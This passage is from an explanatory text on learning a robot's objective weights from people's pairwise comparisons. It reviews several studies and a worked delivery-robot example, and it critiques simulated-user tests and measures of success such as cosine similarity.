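Results with real people vary much more than that. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated household robot to search for objects under any weighting of five objectives: speed, a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects, and safety. People then compared trajectories for five scenarios, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. The researchers checked the learned weights against those experts had set for each scenario.

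In each question, people compared either two single trajectories or two groups of trajectories, with each group produced by its own weights. A group shows a driving style more clearly than a single trajectory does, so the choice is less ambiguous. The table gives the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the experts' weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Question | Answers | Trajectories watched | Similarity to experts' weights |
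|---|---|---|---|
| Single trajectories | 50 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Single trajectories | 500 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 |

Groups did far better than single trajectories for the same number of trajectories watched. But the two kinds of question also used different fitting methods, and the one for single trajectories forced the weights to sum to one and left out β, the mistake that earlier turned a ratio of 2 into 8. The paper also reports an index of how unevenly the weight is spread, which was 0.8 for single trajectories at every sample size. On the standard Gini scale, five objectives reach 0.8 only when one of them has all the weight. If the paper's index works the same way, the fit always put all the weight on one objective, and a better fitting method might have needed far fewer than 500 answers.

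Learning from simulated users took fewer answers. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* tested its method on choosing the parts of a computer and on planning a route with up to 10 stops. Each task had 20 simulated users, who answered 100 questions according to a Bradley-Terry model with an option for indifference. The program kept 25 estimates of the weights and looked for solutions that scored well on average but on which the estimates disagreed. It chose the two options in each question from different clusters of solutions so that they would not be too similar.

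The researchers measured regret, the percentage of utility a user loses by getting the program's solution instead of the best one. For the computer, average regret fell to 10% after 50 questions and ended at 2.2%, with 80% of the simulated buyers indifferent between the program's solution and the best one. For the route, it fell to 10% after 20 questions and ended at 0.5%, with all of the planners indifferent.

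Showing different kinds of solutions greatly improved the results. Without the clusters, 98% of the route questions compared two similar solutions, regret after 100 questions was 13.5% instead of 0.5%, and only 40% of the users were satisfied. For the computer, a version that selected only for disagreement ended with 8.0% regret, and one that selected only for high utility ended with 2.7%.

Shao and colleagues prove how many comparisons are enough, but they don't test the result on people or simulated users. They assume users always answer correctly when comparing policies, unless the policies' values differ by less than a small amount ε, in which case users answer "indistinguishable". For k objectives, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), so doubling the objectives slightly more than doubles the comparisons.

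The method compares policies with a mixture that includes doing nothing. Here is a simplified version for the delivery robot, where staying at home scores (0, 0) and ε is 0.1:

1. The owner compares A with B and prefers B, which becomes the benchmark.
2. The program offers a choice between A and a 50% chance of B, with the robot otherwise staying at home. The mixture is worth 3 to the owner and A is worth 5, so the owner picks A.
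3. The program searches for the point of indifference by trying chances of 75%, 87.5%, 81.25% and 84.4%. The last mixture is worth 5.06, which the owner cannot distinguish from A.
4. A is therefore worth about 0.844 times as much as B. Solving 3w₁ + w₂ = 0.844 × (w₁ + 2.5w₂) gives a clearance weight of 1.94 times the speed weight.

Six answers bring the program close to the true ratio of 2, but only because the owner makes no mistakes. The search moves towards the hardest questions, whereas choosing questions by information gain avoids them. An owner who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 would choose correctly between A and the 87.5% mixture only 56% of the time, and one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. The owner also has to judge gambles by their average value, which many people don't do.

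Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the most comparisons, with 10,000 per objective for a simulated firefighting task and 7,000 for a route-choice task. From these, the program learned how to score each objective, such as comfort or sustainability, and each answer gave exactly how much better one trajectory was. The program then learned the weights from demonstrations by simulated agents, so these figures don't show how many answers an owner must give once the objectives already have scores. For that case, the paper proves that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough for p features if the answers are this exact.

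### Why simulated users flatter a method

Most of these numbers come from simulated users whose answers follow the formula that the program fits. They judge trajectories by exactly the objectives that the program scores, never get tired, and make only the kinds of mistakes the formula accounts for. Such tests can fairly compare ways to choose questions, but they leave out most of the reasons the method might fail with people.

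Choosing questions actively can make the difference larger. Suppose the program again has only the candidates (1, 2) and (2, 1), and asks the question with Δ = (4, −4). After one answer, it assigns 98% probability to one candidate. This is accurate for a simulated owner who follows the model, because 98% of that owner's answers are correct. An owner who also answers at random 10% of the time gives the wrong answer in 6.6% of cases instead of 1.8%. The program would then assign 98% probability to the wrong candidate more than three times as often as it should, and tests with simulated owners who follow the model would never reveal this.

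The way a simulation is set up can also favor the method being tested. The study on computers and routes tuned its settings on ten other simulated users from the same population. It also drew users' route weights from a distribution that made all five nearly equal, which may have made the problem easier. The study leaves real-world testing to future work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to real data.

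### What counts as success

These studies measure success in three ways, which can disagree.

**Weight alignment** compares the learned weights with the true ones, usually by cosine similarity. Real people's true weights are unknown, so researchers must use a substitute, such as the experts' weights for Hwang and colleagues' scenarios. But participants may have disagreed with the experts about what a scenario called for.

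Cosine similarity also makes poor estimates look good. In one of the paper's examples, an expert gives the most important objective a weight of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. Equal weights, which require no answers from anyone, would have a similarity of 0.71 to the expert's. By comparison, the 0.36 from 50 answers is very poor, and 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds.

The measure also depends on the units. The weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a similarity of 0.80. Measuring clearance on the ten times finer scale from earlier changes them to (1, 0.2) and (2, 0.1), which raises their similarity to 0.99.

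**Predicted answers** are easier to check with real people. The program sets some answers aside, fits the weights to the rest, and counts how many of the set-aside answers the weights predict correctly. This score depends on how hard the questions are. Even the true weights predict only 73% of the owner's answers about A and B, so 73% may be the best achievable score on questions like that one. The same score could be poor on questions where one run is much better on both objectives, because almost any sensible weights predict that the owner will choose that run.

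Good predictions do not guarantee correct weights either. One simulated agent in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' route task had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 instead, because fuel use and travel time are closely linked on these roads. Yet it predicted 95% of the agent's preferences between random trajectories, and the routes it planned scored almost the same as the agent's on all three objectives.

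**Satisfaction with the behaviour** matters most to the owner. Errors in the weights don't matter if they never change what the robot does, so Shao and colleagues prove a bound on the value of the final policy instead of the error in the weights. A badly wrong weight does little harm if the available policies barely differ on that objective. But the same error may matter after a change, such as the new motor in the earlier example.

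In the household robot experiment, high weight alignment did not ensure high satisfaction. Hwang and colleagues showed participants a scenario with two trajectories, one planned for that scenario and one for another. With the weights from groups of two, which had a similarity of 0.94 to the experts', participants picked the matching trajectory 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With weights that a language model wrote from a description of the scenario, they picked it almost as often, 60% of the time, although the similarity was only 0.61. The robot may not have followed its weights well enough for people to see the difference, or one trajectory may have been too little to judge by.

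The owner's satisfaction is therefore the most important test, but it also depends on the planner and on which runs are possible. If the owner dislikes the result, checking the model's predictions on held-out answers can help locate the fault. Poor predictions suggest that the weights or the model are wrong, while good predictions suggest that the fault is in the planner.

For the delivery robot, an engineer could set aside every fifth answer to check predictions. The owner could then compare runs planned with the learned weights against runs planned with equal weights, without knowing which is which. If the owner shows no preference for the learned-weight runs across many such pairs, the questions have not yet improved the robot's behaviour.
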